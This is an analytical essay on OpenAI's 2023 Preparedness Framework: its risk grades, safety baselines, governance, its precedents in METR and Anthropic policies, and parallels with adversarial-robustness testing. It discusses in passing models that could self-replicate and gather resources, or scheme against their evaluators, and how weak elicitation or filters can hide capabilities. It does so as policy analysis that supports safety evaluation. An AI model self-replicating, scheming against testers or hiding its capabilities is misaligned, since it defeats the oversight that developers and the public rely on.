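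Mowshowitz would have liked real grades. He offered his own guesses for GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model: Medium for cybersecurity and unknown unknowns, Low for persuasion and autonomy, and between Low and Medium for CBRN, which he felt he knew too little about.

He also questioned whether the safeguards in the examples would remove the danger. In the template, a model's political persuasiveness falls from Medium to Low after mitigations. If the safeguard works by making the model refuse political requests, the model can still persuade and could be used to do so on other subjects. He proposed testing the protected model on something harmless, such as persuading people to keep a gratitude journal. A model that succeeds at this could probably also persuade them to buy related products.

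The biology tests drew the harshest criticism. In the main example, OpenAI proposed to recruit PhD biologists and undergraduates who had taken some biology. Participants would write instructions for developing a dangerous biological agent, some using only a search engine and others also using a GPT model. Evaluators would compare the instructions for accuracy, completeness and innovation. According to Mowshowitz, a biologist named Gunn called the process nonsense and thought OpenAI had apparently devised it without consulting any scientist.

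Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had to deal with the ambiguities Gunn had found, but thought Gunn's verdict a bit too harsh. Gunn was asking whether a laboratory could run the tests from the draft's instructions and learn something useful. It could not, but Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had not yet meant the draft to be used that way. He hoped OpenAI would consult scientists next. OpenAI may have known it lacked expertise, since IBJ reported that it was hiring national security specialists from outside AI and beginning talks with the agency that oversees nuclear technology in the United States.

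The defence is fair for a beta version, but until the tests existed, nobody could say which models would be graded High, and the rules that depended on the grades could hardly be applied. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the scorecard became a set of "Capabilities Reports" in 2025.

### Three safety baselines

A safety baseline ties security, deployment or further development to a risk grade. The framework has three:

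1. **Security.** If a model reaches High or Critical before mitigations in any category, or if OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company must have hardened its security against theft of the model by the time it reaches High.
2. **Deployment.** OpenAI may deploy a model only if its grade after mitigations is Medium or Low in every category.
3. **Development.** OpenAI may develop a model further only if its grade after mitigations is High or below in every category.

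A grade in a single category is enough to trigger a rule. Suppose that, after mitigations, a model is graded High for persuasion and Low for cybersecurity, CBRN and autonomy. OpenAI may not deploy it, because one grade is High. If Low counts as 1 and Critical as 4, the model's average is 1.5. A model graded Medium in all four categories has a higher average, 2, but OpenAI may deploy it.

| Grades after mitigations (cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, autonomy) | Average | May OpenAI deploy it? | May OpenAI develop it further? |
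|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, Medium, Medium, Medium | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Low, Low, High, Low | 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Low, Low, Low, Critical | 1.75 | No | No |

OpenAI reasoned that abilities in different fields may improve at different rates, so waiting for all of them to rise would be unsafe. Mowshowitz singled out this rule for praise.

Under the second baseline, OpenAI may release a model that is Medium after mitigations, even if it was High before them. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* reported this incorrectly, saying that OpenAI would not release a model that was High before mitigations or Medium after them. The actual rule is considerably more permissive, and it depends heavily on whether the safeguards work.

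OpenAI may also restrict access as a safeguard, and noted that releasing a model only to trusted parties could be an effective way to lower its grade. Mowshowitz could accept this for CBRN and perhaps for cybersecurity, but generally not for persuasion or autonomy, where the trusted users would themselves be exposed to the model. He worried more that engineers might adjust a model until it just passed the tests. On a continuous scale where Medium is 2 and High is 3, he was content for OpenAI to release a model that was truly a 2, but not one that had been adjusted down to 2.9.

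OpenAI also defined deployment narrowly, as releasing a technology "for external impact". The second baseline therefore does not prevent OpenAI's staff from using a High model inside the company, where only the other two baselines apply.

On security, OpenAI listed measures that it "might" need, such as limiting access to a small group of named people and running the model only in restricted environments. Mowshowitz liked that OpenAI would use forecasts to start this work before a model became dangerous. But he objected to the word "might" because he thought OpenAI should take some of these steps immediately, since a company with the leading model has the most to lose from theft.

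### Does the third rule stop development too late?

Mowshowitz disagreed most strongly with the third baseline, on further development. He read it to mean that OpenAI would stop development once a model was Critical even after mitigations. He argued that the company would by then already have a Critical model, which would be dangerous to keep even without further training. He wanted OpenAI to halt whenever the next stage of training might plausibly produce a model that was Critical before mitigations, and to consider deleting any model that reached that level by accident.

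OpenAI's text partly answers the objection about timing. The third baseline also applies to forecasts, and the mitigations must be in place by the time a model reaches Critical. In the hypothetical case of the new prompting method, OpenAI suspends training because of a forecast for six months ahead. It resumes training once the team has shown that safeguards will keep the model at High.

But this does not settle the main dispute, which is whether safeguards should count at all at the Critical level. Under the framework, a model that is Critical before mitigation may remain in development as long as its safeguards keep its post-mitigation grade at High or below. Mowshowitz's response to this passage began "No no no no no!" A model that can break into any computer or persuade almost anyone might do harm during training, before anyone has tested its safeguards, and nobody knows that the training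 process itself is safe. Someone who trusts the safeguards will see OpenAI's rule as a sensible way to continue useful work, including safety research, which the rule expressly allows, but if the safeguards are unreliable, the rule permits the models it is supposed to prevent.

OpenAI added two conditions. It would keep increasing a model's capabilities only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe, and it would need dependable evidence that a Critical model would not begin tasks at that level unless explicitly told to. Mowshowitz accepted that the first condition could cover a lot if the company applied it in good faith, but thought people could too easily fool themselves at such a moment. He also did not see how anyone could obtain the evidence required by the second for a model that was Critical in persuasion.

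### Who decides?

Four bodies handle a decision under the framework:

- **The Preparedness team** runs the tests, keeps the scorecard up to date and sends a monthly report to the other three.
- **The Safety Advisory Group** assesses the team's evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and its chair in consultation with the board. Membership rotates every year, and the chair has the final word within the group.
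- **The leadership**, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the decision.
- **The board of directors** receives the documentation without having to ask for it, and may reverse the decision.

OpenAI gave the example of a newly trained model that reaches High in persuasion before mitigations. The team reports the grade with its evidence, and the chair of the advisory group accepts it, which triggers the security and deployment baselines. The team consults colleagues and draws up safeguards, the advisory group endorses the plan, and the leadership approves it. The board sees the papers and does not object. OpenAI deploys the model only after further tests and, in this case, an outside audit confirm that the safeguards reduce the persuasion risk to Medium.

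The framework set a faster procedure for urgent risks and required the group to call for a safety drill at least once a year, so that people could practise their responses and learn how well they worked under commercial pressure. OpenAI also asked the group to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible without compromising safety. It described a pause in deployment or development as a last resort that might be necessary.

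The press paid the most attention to the board's right to reverse a decision, which came a month after the directors had dismissed Altman and then failed to prevent his return. Mowshowitz thought it very good that directors now had an option other than firing the chief executive, but he wondered whether they would be properly informed and feel able to use it. The automatic reports address the first concern, at least on paper.

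Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* was more doubtful, because several directors interested in AI safety had left and the new board was friendlier to Altman. This is a reasonable point about incentives, but it overstates how much the board had changed, because Adam D'Angelo, one of the three directors at the time, had also been on the board that dismissed Altman. Madry told IBJ that he believed the board took the risks of AI seriously.

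Only the board can stop a release that OpenAI's leadership has approved. OpenAI wrote that the leadership can decide without the advisory group's participation, and that the group has no power to "filibuster". Mowshowitz objected that this treats a decision to proceed the same way as a decision to halt. He would have required all four bodies to approve a risky deployment or a decision to continue past a checkpoint, and given each of them a "big red button" for emergencies. He compared the arrangement to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but not veto, while the people in charge were under political pressure. OpenAI's arrangement makes one person clearly responsible, but it also lets a chief executive with commercial reasons to release a model overrule every safety specialist in the company, unless the directors step in.

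### An advisory group of insiders

Nine days before publication, an audience member at Madry's talk raised a different objection to the advisory group, saying that all its members would come from OpenAI and that people who choose to work there are not a neutral sample. The questioner asked whether the company would bring in outside auditors from universities or the existing pool of AI safety researchers.

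Madry called the criticism a good point. He replied that the group's job was to guide OpenAI's internal decisions, and that he had never said all of its information would come from inside the company. OpenAI was working to build a community of red-teamers and independent auditors, a field he described as still nascent. He also conceded the main part of the criticism, saying "I really don't like groupthink" and accepting that a small number of people with similar experiences would fall into it, however brilliant they were. The group would at least draw on product and research staff as well as the three safety teams.

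The published framework kept the advisory group internal, and Mowshowitz repeated the request for outside members. OpenAI instead provided for independent third parties to audit the scorecard's tests and the corresponding safeguards by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. The advisory group would set the audit schedule, and the leadership or the board could ask for more audits.

That only partly addresses the problem Madry had acknowledged. An auditor can check whether a test was sound and its result accurate, but groupthink is more likely to affect the group's later discussion of how much the evidence matters and what to recommend. The framework gives outsiders no part in that discussion. OpenAI was also unsure whether it could find the auditors it wanted. Both of its hypothetical scenarios include an outside audit, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

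Another audience member asked about a simple way for people outside the company to report concerns. Madry first thought the question was about internal reporting, so he described the team's monthly reports and said OpenAI planned to publish at least some versions of them. After the questioner clarified, Madry said outside reports would be one of the sources for the work on unknown unknowns. The framework lists community red-teaming and observed misuse among the evidence for the scorecard, but it doesn't set up a dedicated channel for outside reports or a schedule for publishing the team's monthly reports.

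## Where did the risk categories and the scorecard come from?

Most parts of the Preparedness Framework had recent precedents when OpenAI published it in December 2023. The company had tested whether GPT-4 could help people with weapons and hacking before releasing it in March, and in September two other organisations had published schemes that tied a model's abilities to the safeguards it needed. OpenAI acknowledged some of these precedents in writing, but for others the only evidence of a link is that the documents resemble each other.

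### What testers looked for in GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the following months looking for dangers in the model, with help from more than 50 outside experts. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the release, lists twelve areas of risk. Four resemble the framework's later categories: the proliferation of weapons, cybersecurity, disinformation, and "risky emergent behaviors", under which OpenAI discussed whether the model could copy itself. The other eight, which include privacy, bias and overreliance, have no counterpart in the framework.

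OpenAI had chosen the areas partly because earlier models had caused problems there and partly because users were showing interest in them. It warned that its way of finding experts favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

The weapons section was only three pages long, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). The experts asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions. In an October update for the British summit on AI safety, OpenAI (2023) reported that GPT-4 had shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, without loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone would not be enough for anyone to acquire such weapons, but could find obscure public information and explain it to a non-expert.

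The framework's sample biology tests likewise compare people who have only a search engine with people who also have a GPT model. OpenAI cited no source for these tests, but they probably continue the GPT-4 work directly, since it designed both within about a year.

The hacking tests had a less visible influence on the framework. Outside specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws if the code was short enough, but was poor at building exploits for them. OpenAI made the same distinction in the framework, leaving the discovery of flaws out of its lowest cybersecurity grade because the harm comes from turning a flaw into an attack.

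OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, early access to GPT-4 to test for self-replication. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, which it regarded as a form of power-seeking. Early versions failed, and ARC concluded that GPT-4 was unlikely to be capable of it. The team that ran the tests, ARC Evals, later became METR.

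### How twelve areas became four

Two lists of risks to test for appeared between GPT-4's release and the creation of the Preparedness team. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC, named nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. In July, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models for biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the effects of tool use, and self-replication, as well as for societal risks such as bias.

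In its October update, OpenAI wrote that outside testers had examined GPT-4 for four "frontier risks": CBRN, cyber risk, tool use and self-replication. These match the headings in the White House commitments almost exactly, although the commitments came four months after GPT-4's release. OpenAI was reporting on how it had kept the commitments, so it presumably sorted its earlier tests under the newer headings. The four risks are therefore poor evidence of how OpenAI categorized risks in March, when it listed twelve.

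In September, Anthropic (2023) published a policy and METR published a general proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The table shows where each of the framework's four categories appears in the earlier documents.

| Document | Weapons | Hacking | Influence on people | Acting without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 tests, March 2023 | Conventional and unconventional weapons | Cybersecurity | Disinformation and influence operations | Self-replication |
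| Shevlane and colleagues, May | Weapons acquisition | Cyber-offence | Persuasion and manipulation; deception | Self-proliferation; AI development |
| White House commitments, July | Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Cyber capabilities | Not listed | Self-replication |
| Anthropic's policy, 19 September | CBRN | Cyber threats | Not listed | Autonomy and replication |
| METR's proposal, 26 September | Bioweapons, as an example | Not listed separately | Not listed | Autonomous replication and adaptation, as an example |
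| OpenAI's announcement of the team, 26 October | CBRN | Cybersecurity | Individualized persuasion | Autonomous replication and adaptation |
| Mądry's Senate statement, 6 December | CBRN | Cybersecurity | Individualized persuasion | Model autonomy |
| OpenAI's framework, 18 December | CBRN | Cybersecurity | Persuasion, including deception | Model autonomy, including AI research |

CBRN and cybersecurity were widely used risk categories by October, so their presence in the framework doesn't point to a particular source. The label "autonomous replication and adaptation" is more revealing because it was METR's name for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges. OpenAI used the label word for word in October. By 6 December it had switched to "model autonomy", a broader term that could also cover a model doing AI research, a danger that METR, Anthropic, and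 Shevlane and colleagues had all already mentioned.

The persuasion category sets OpenAI's framework apart from the two September documents. Anthropic limited its policy to damage that an AI model causes directly, leaving out "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", and dealt with misinformation in separate work. The closest precedents for OpenAI's category are its own tests of GPT-4 for disinformation and the list by Shevlane and colleagues. OpenAI dropped the word "individualized" between 6 and 18 December, and the final category covers articles written for a mass audience as well as conversations with one person.

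Mądry's Senate statement also includes the workstream for "unknown unknowns", which is missing from the October announcement. OpenAI therefore added it to the plan within about six weeks.

### Why these four?

OpenAI described the categories as a minimal set of "tripwires". Each tripwire only has to detect a step on the way to a catastrophe, and together they are meant to cover every route to one. The GPT-4 report instead surveyed the problems a new product might cause. This difference in purpose helps explain why the framework's list is so much shorter and omits problems such as bias and overreliance.

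The same reasoning may explain why some capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues named have no category of their own. Long-horizon planning, for example, is dangerous mainly because of what a model can do with it. A model that plans well should do better at buying servers or completing freelance jobs, which are among the framework's sample tests for autonomy. OpenAI did not give this explanation, but it fits the company's stated wish for a compact list.

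OpenAI said that grouping risks into categories would help it test models, because it expected further training or specially written prompts to bring out more of a model's ability in one domain at a time. Testers can train a model on hacking, for example, to learn how dangerous it could become as a hacking tool. They have to choose a domain first because they cannot train a model to be dangerous in general.

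OpenAI acknowledged that it drew some of the boundaries between categories for convenience. For example, it counted social engineering (tricking people into giving away passwords or access) under cyber risk in its report on GPT-4, but put tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion in the framework. Moving a test matters less than it would if OpenAI averaged the grades, because a High grade in any one category is enough to block a release. It can still matter because each category defines High differently.

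### What did the Preparedness Challenge add?

About 70% of the entrants to OpenAI's competition for ideas about misuse stressed persuasion. OpenAI had already listed persuasion in the post that announced the competition, so the entries cannot be why it became a category. The company published the framework almost two weeks before the competition closed on 31 December, but it may have read some entries by then, since they came in on a rolling basis.

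The figure is also weaker evidence of what outsiders feared than it seems. In the entry form, *Preparedness Challenge*, OpenAI asked people to imagine that they were malicious actors with unrestricted access to its models for transcription, speech, images and text. It suggested that they consider the categories in the announcement, or another one. The only example it gave was an attacker who shuts down the power grid by using a synthetic voice to persuade workers at critical infrastructure facilities to install malware. Entrants who had just read about individualized persuasion, and then an example that depended on it, had good reason to write about it too.

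OpenAI graded the entries for technical rigour, uniqueness, clarity and the scale of the possible damage. Because it rewarded uniqueness, the most common idea had no special advantage, and the published winners covered a wider range of threats. These threats included setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, finding targets for blackmail, and reconstructing classified information. OpenAI said the entries had revealed new types of risk, and it made the exercise part of its work on unknown unknowns. The entries on persuasion gave the company threat models, such as online radicalisation and political influence, for a category it already had. It was studying persuasion when it announced the results.

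### Responsible scaling policies

A responsible scaling policy makes a developer's progress conditional on its safeguards. METR, then called ARC Evals, named five parts that a good policy should have, and OpenAI's framework has a counterpart to each.

| Part of METR's proposal | What the developer must settle | Counterpart in OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which abilities would make it unsafe to continue | Definitions of High and Critical |
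| Protections | Which safeguards it needs | Mitigations and security measures |
| Evaluation | How it will catch early warning signs | Scorecard tests and forecasts |
| Response | Whether it will pause if safeguards fall behind | Safety baselines for deployment and development |
| Accountability | How others can check that it keeps its commitments | Outside audits, the advisory group and the board |

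The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* likewise judged OpenAI's document "structurally similar" to this outline, despite its new terminology.

OpenAI knew of the proposal. In the framework, it recognised other organisations for "contributing to action in this space", named responsible scaling policies as its example, and linked to METR's post, but it did not say that it took its design from the proposal. In 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new legal requirements, described its approach as drawing on the proposal "first introduced by METR". That statement does not apply to the 2023 text, but OpenAI very likely drew on the proposal then too, given the later statement, the link and the matching structure.

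METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design of responsible scaling policies, and he was also one of Madry's co-authors on the 2011 paper about network flows. That paper came twelve years before the framework and is not evidence that the two discussed it.

METR's proposal was stricter than OpenAI's framework about internal deployment. In METR's example of a model that could help someone make bioweapons, a developer that cannot prevent such use must not deploy the model even internally, whereas OpenAI's deployment rule covers only release outside the company. METR was more permissive about competition. It allowed a developer that had exhausted other options to continue scaling because less careful rivals posed an unacceptable danger, provided the developer openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic also foresaw loosening its rules in an extreme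 emergency. OpenAI's 2023 framework contains no such exception.

### Levels or grades?

Anthropic documented the influences on its own policy much more fully than OpenAI did. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said that METR's work had "inspired our approach" and that it had loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed its models at the time at level 2, defined level 3, and promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model.

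A biosafety level is mainly a set of precautions, and so is an AI Safety Level. OpenAI's grades instead describe what a model can do, and separate rules attach precautions to them. OpenAI grades a model in each category, whereas Anthropic assigns it one level. OpenAI defined its top grade from the start, though it admitted that the thresholds were speculative. Anthropic postponed defining distant levels because it thought the definitions would not last.

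Elsewhere the two documents are very similar. Both set the economic threshold for a catastrophe at hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic separated "deployment risks", which arise from active use of a model, from "containment risks", which arise from merely possessing one. Three months later OpenAI divided its mitigations into containment measures against risks of "possession" and deployment mitigations against risks of "active use". This wording is unlikely to have arisen independently, though OpenAI cited no source for it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also noted that both documents concentrate on misuse.

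### How hard and how often to test

Anthropic had already committed to testing for more than a model's ordinary behaviour. A model reaches level 3 if it has a dangerous ability immediately or can acquire one through additional work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. This work includes fine-tuning, better prompts and connecting the model to tools, using the best techniques known at the time. If a model cost $100 million to train, evaluators have to consider what someone could do with nearly $1 million more.

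Anthropic's reason for this rule applies equally to OpenAI's pre-mitigation grade. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not remove its knowledge, and a thief could almost certainly undo that training for less than the 1% budget. Refusals therefore have no bearing on how dangerous the stolen model would be. OpenAI also promised to use the best known elicitation techniques, but it set no budget, so its framework is less clear about how much effort is enough.

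Mowshowitz had praised OpenAI for testing at every doubling of effective compute, when Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase, but that comparison leaves out two of Anthropic's other commitments. Anthropic would also test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, and it aimed to set its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, with a sixfold margin in effective compute.

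A shorter interval between tests is not by itself safer than a longer one with a safety margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and Anthropic's tests should give a warning at 100. If developers test a model at 99 units, just too early for the warning, the next test is due at 396, which is still safely below 600. Suppose instead that a company tests at every doubling, but its tests detect only the dangerous level. A model that passes at 599 units may reach 1,198 before the next required test. OpenAI did have other protections, including forecasts and a general promise to test as often as necessary.

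OpenAI may have taken its testing interval from Anthropic's document, which suggested testing at every doubling for its higher levels. OpenAI may equally have wanted to be stricter than Anthropic, or have chosen a round number.

### The board shared with Microsoft

OpenAI explicitly named one source of the framework, the Deployment Safety Board it ran with Microsoft, its main investor. The board had to approve any model above a certain level of capability before either company could release it, and GPT-4 was the first such model. In its October update, OpenAI said it had learned "valuable lessons" from the board's review of GPT-4 and would use them in designing and implementing the framework.

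OpenAI did not specify the lessons, and the framework it published in December does not mention the board. But OpenAI did describe a gap in the board's role, which covered deployment decisions but not earlier ones, such as whether to train a model of a given capability. The framework's rule on further development fills that gap, so it plausibly came from the experience with GPT-4, although METR's proposal had already called for limits on development.

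### Why not call it a responsible scaling policy?

When OpenAI announced the team, it used the working title "Risk-Informed Development Policy" for the framework. It said the policy would cover tests and monitoring, a "spectrum of protective actions", and a structure for accountability and oversight. The published framework has the same main elements, so OpenAI had the outline more than seven weeks before publication, though perhaps not the details.

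The October update already uses the name "Preparedness Framework", although it has the same date as the announcement. Either OpenAI was using both names, or someone revised the update later. In the update, OpenAI explained that it had avoided the term "responsible scaling policy" because a model's abilities can increase dramatically without a significant increase in scale, for example through better algorithms, and the framework was meant to apply whatever the cause.

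This is a reasonable objection to the word "scaling" in its usual sense, but it does not identify a difference between the policies. Anthropic had said in a footnote that it counted algorithmic improvements as scaling, and METR had defined the word even more broadly, to include improvements in prompting, tools and fine-tuning. Some readers still preferred OpenAI's name. Mowshowitz had objected to the older name as inaccurate, and the Federation of American Scientists thought "Preparedness Framework" expressed the basic idea more clearly.

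### Risk before and after safeguards

The GPT-4 report also compares a model with safeguards to the same model without them. "GPT-4-early" could follow instructions but had minimal safeguards, while "GPT-4-launch", the release version, had further training to make it harmless. This comparison is the clearest forerunner of the scorecard's two columns, and OpenAI published it in March 2023, two months before Madry reportedly joined the company.

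The earlier comparison was less demanding than the tests OpenAI promised in the framework, which would cover both base models and versions fine-tuned for misuse. In the comparison, OpenAI did not use the base model, because the experts had found it hard to work with, and it excluded custom fine-tuning from the report.

Pre-mitigation and post-mitigation risk clearly resemble inherent and residual risk in ordinary risk management. Inherent risk is the risk before any controls, and residual risk is what remains once the controls are in place. The owner of a paper warehouse, for example, may rate the danger of fire as high without sprinklers and moderate with them. OpenAI cited no risk-management standard in 2023, but in 2025 it asked its Safety Advisory Group to assess "residual risk". In 2026 it named two sets of guidance on managing AI risk, ISO 42001 and a framework from the American standards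 agency NIST. ISO 42001 came out only in December 2023, too late to have shaped the original design.

OpenAI's scorecard also differs from ordinary risk management in two practical ways. The warehouse owner has to estimate the inherent risk, because nobody would remove the sprinklers to find out, whereas OpenAI can test a version of its model that has no safeguards. Risk managers also usually combine how bad an event would be with how likely it is, and the familiar risk matrix plots one against the other. OpenAI's table, which Axios described as a "matrix approach", instead sets categories of danger against the presence or absence of safeguards. Its grades depend mainly on what a model can do and do not include an estimate of how many people would try to misuse it.

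The names of the four grades closely match those in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used method for rating security flaws in software, which has used Low, Medium, High and Critical since its third version in 2015. OpenAI was familiar with severity ratings of some kind, because it paid people who reported security flaws from $200 for low-severity findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones.

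Four such common words are weak evidence of borrowing, and the two scales produce their grades differently. In the security system, an analyst answers set questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a password, and a formula turns the answers into a score out of ten. OpenAI's staff compare test results with a written definition instead of using a formula, and the chair of the advisory group decides whether the evidence supports the proposed grade.

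## Did robustness research shape the framework?

The Preparedness Framework resembles robustness research most in how OpenAI planned to test its models and least in how much OpenAI planned to show outsiders. It is harder to establish whether Madry's old field explains the resemblance, because OpenAI cited no robustness research in the framework and people with other backgrounds were writing similar rules at the time.

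### Five habits, one document

Robustness researchers start by specifying the attacker, and OpenAI did so only in part. It came closest in the CBRN category, where a model's grade depends on whether the model helps existing experts, people who have taken an introductory course, or anyone. These grades specify what the attacker knows, but not how much time, money and equipment they have. In the cybersecurity category, OpenAI mentioned Russian disinformation groups in explaining the Medium threshold, but it defined the grades by what the model can do. Its definitions of the persuasion grades don't include an attacker.

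Carlini and colleagues wanted a precise threat model because a claim without one is hard to refute, and the framework has this problem. A model can reach High in the CBRN category by giving "meaningfully improved assistance" to people with basic training. Two evaluators could agree on every test result but disagree about whether the improvement was meaningful, and neither could prove the other wrong. OpenAI meant its tests to settle such questions, but in 2023 their pass marks were placeholders.

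Model autonomy is the risk category that least fits the usual threat models of robustness research, in which a person attacks a model. An autonomous model might itself work against the people testing it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* argued that once a model could cause a catastrophe by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims), its developer should test whether the company's controls would hold. The post also asked what evidence would satisfy OpenAI that a model rated Critical would not start dangerous tasks unprompted.

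The framework resembles robustness research much more closely in judging by the worst case. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to test for "any possible worst-case scenarios" in each category, but on the next page narrowed this to the worst case "we know of". It repeated the narrower promise in its rules for testing. A High risk grade in one category is also enough to block a release, however low the other grades are.

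The framework is strict about using the best available attacks on models without safeguards, but vague about doing so once safeguards are added. For the pre-mitigation grade, OpenAI promised to use tailored prompts and to test versions of the model fine-tuned for misuse. Its evaluators also have full access to the model, as Kerckhoffs' principle would require. For the post-mitigation grade, OpenAI planned to run "the same evaluations" on the model with its safeguards, again looking for the worst known case.

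A robustness researcher would be suspicious of this plan. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 dangerous questions, and OpenAI then adds a filter that recognises how those questions are worded. If evaluators ask the same questions again, the score may fall to zero, even though someone who rephrases them would still get 40 answers. An adaptive attack would look for wordings that get past the filter. Athalye and colleagues wanted a new adaptive attack every time someone changed a defence, and Tramèr and colleagues found that each defence needed an attack tuned to it. OpenAI's promise to look for the worst known case may have included such attacks, but OpenAI did not say so.

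The framework also does little to account for a failed attack being poor evidence of safety. OpenAI promised to repeat its tests and asked the Safety Advisory Group to judge the strength of the evidence. But it set no minimum for how hard testers must try before accepting that they found nothing, and it may release a model that passes. OpenAI explicitly required "dependable evidence" for a reassuring conclusion only at the Critical level.

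OpenAI departed furthest from robustness research in limiting how outsiders could attack its models. It planned audits and said it would continue to give researchers and governments access to them. But in its October 2023 update for the British summit, it said that it did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models to anyone except Microsoft. It had good reason to withhold them, because publishing a model fine-tuned for cyberattacks would create the danger that the test was supposed to measure. Mądry and colleagues could safely publish their network because it only read handwritten digits. OpenAI also had no way to disable a stolen copy of a model as a cryptographer can replace a stolen key.

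### The scorecard as a formula

OpenAI described its scoring rules only in words. Writing them as a formula makes them easier to compare with the min-max objective of 2017, but the formula is a reconstruction and not something OpenAI published:

$$G_c(M)=\max_{e\in K_c} g_c(M,e)$$

M is a version of the model, with or without safeguards, and c is one of the four categories. K_c is the set of elicitation methods known for that category, such as tailored prompts or fine-tuning. g_c(M, e) is the grade that the test results support when evaluators use method e. A category's grade is therefore the highest that any known method brings out. The strictest rule then follows from the highest category:

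$$G(M)=\max_{c} G_c(M)$$

The security baseline depends on G without safeguards, and the deployment and development baselines depend on G with them. (The formula leaves out forecasts, which can trigger the same rules earlier.)

The table gives invented grades for a model without safeguards.

| Elicitation method | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
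| Tailored prompts | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Fine-tuning for misuse | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Category grade | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Because one category is rated High, OpenAI would have to protect this model from theft and add safeguards before releasing it. Evaluators who used only prompts would have found nothing above Medium, and OpenAI could have released the model as it was.

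The reconstruction and the min-max objective both involve searching for the worst an opponent can do. Mądry and colleagues trained their networks to make the worst-case loss as small as possible, while OpenAI only set a limit. Under the framework, a model that barely reaches Medium is as eligible for release as one rated Low in every category.

In one respect the framework is closer to a pure worst case than the 2017 formula, because OpenAI takes a second maximum, over the categories, where the formula averages over images.

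The sets also differ. Mądry and colleagues looked for a guarantee against every change in their set S, not just a defence against "specific known attacks". Athalye and colleagues likewise wrote that a strong defence must withstand future attacks within its threat model. OpenAI's set K contains only the methods that its evaluators know.

Finding a better attack on an image classifier within S therefore improves researchers' estimate of the classifier's true worst case without changing that worst case. But if OpenAI's evaluators find a better way of prompting a model, K grows and the official grade can rise even though the model is the same, much as in OpenAI's hypothetical cybersecurity scenario.

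OpenAI can reasonably reply that nobody can calculate the true maximum for a frontier model, or for most neural networks, and that it was being honest about this by writing "known". That justifies the measurement, but not the rule that ties a model's release to the known grade without adding a margin for methods that other people may discover later.

The framework's scale would make a margin hard to state. The loss in the 2017 formula is a number, so researchers can measure how much a stronger attack raises it. They can also plot how often attacks succeed as the permitted changes grow, and see how quickly a defence fails. OpenAI's grades are ordinal, with an order but no fixed distances between them. Nobody can say whether the step from Medium to High is as large as the step from High to Critical, or require a model to stay half a grade below the limit.

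Mądry and colleagues tried to find out how much their search might be missing. They took five images from each of two standard datasets and restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each image. The final losses clustered together without outliers. They concluded that gradient-based attacks were unlikely to find anything much worse, though they conceded that isolated worse cases might exist. The framework does not require a similar check, but OpenAI could run one by having several teams evaluate the same model independently and seeing whether their grades agree.

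It also leaves open how evaluators should combine the results of different methods. Suppose tailored prompts let a model complete 40 of 100 hacking tasks and fine-tuning lets it complete 35, with 15 tasks in both groups. With the best single method, the model completes 40 tasks, but an attacker who can choose a method for each task can complete 40 + 35 − 15 = 60. If High began at 50, the model would be Medium by the first count and High by the second. Carlini and colleagues settled the same question for image classifiers by counting an image as safe only if it survived every attack, which corresponds to the stricter count of 60.

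### Why weak tests reassure people

A weak attack makes a defence look strong for the same reason that weak elicitation makes a model look harmless. Both tests take the highest result across the methods tried, and adding methods can never lower that maximum. A tester who leaves methods out can therefore only underestimate how badly a defence fails or how capable a model is.

Testers also have a motive to stop early. Researchers who test their own defence usually hope the attack fails, and a company that tests its own model usually hopes to release it. Carlini and colleagues quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that you are "the easiest person to fool". They added that attacks very often fail only because someone applied them wrongly. An evaluator can similarly miss a dangerous capability, for example by giving a model the wrong tools for a hacking task or too little time to finish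 it.

Robustness tests and dangerous-capability evaluations are alike only in that both can miss problems. If an attacker changes an image within the permitted limits and the classifier gets it wrong, the failure is indisputable. A positive result from a dangerous-capability evaluation is more open to argument. If biology students write better instructions for making a biological agent when they have a GPT model, this does not prove that they could make the agent. Such an evaluation can overstate the danger as well as understate it, and better elicitation does not correct an overstatement.

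An attacker on an image classifier tries to make the model perform badly, while an evaluator of dangerous capabilities tries to get a model to perform as well as possible at something harmful. Techniques for changing pixels are therefore of little direct use to the evaluator, although the same reasoning about incomplete searches applies to both. Madry made a similar distinction when an interviewer asked him about his research.

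### What Madry said about the connection

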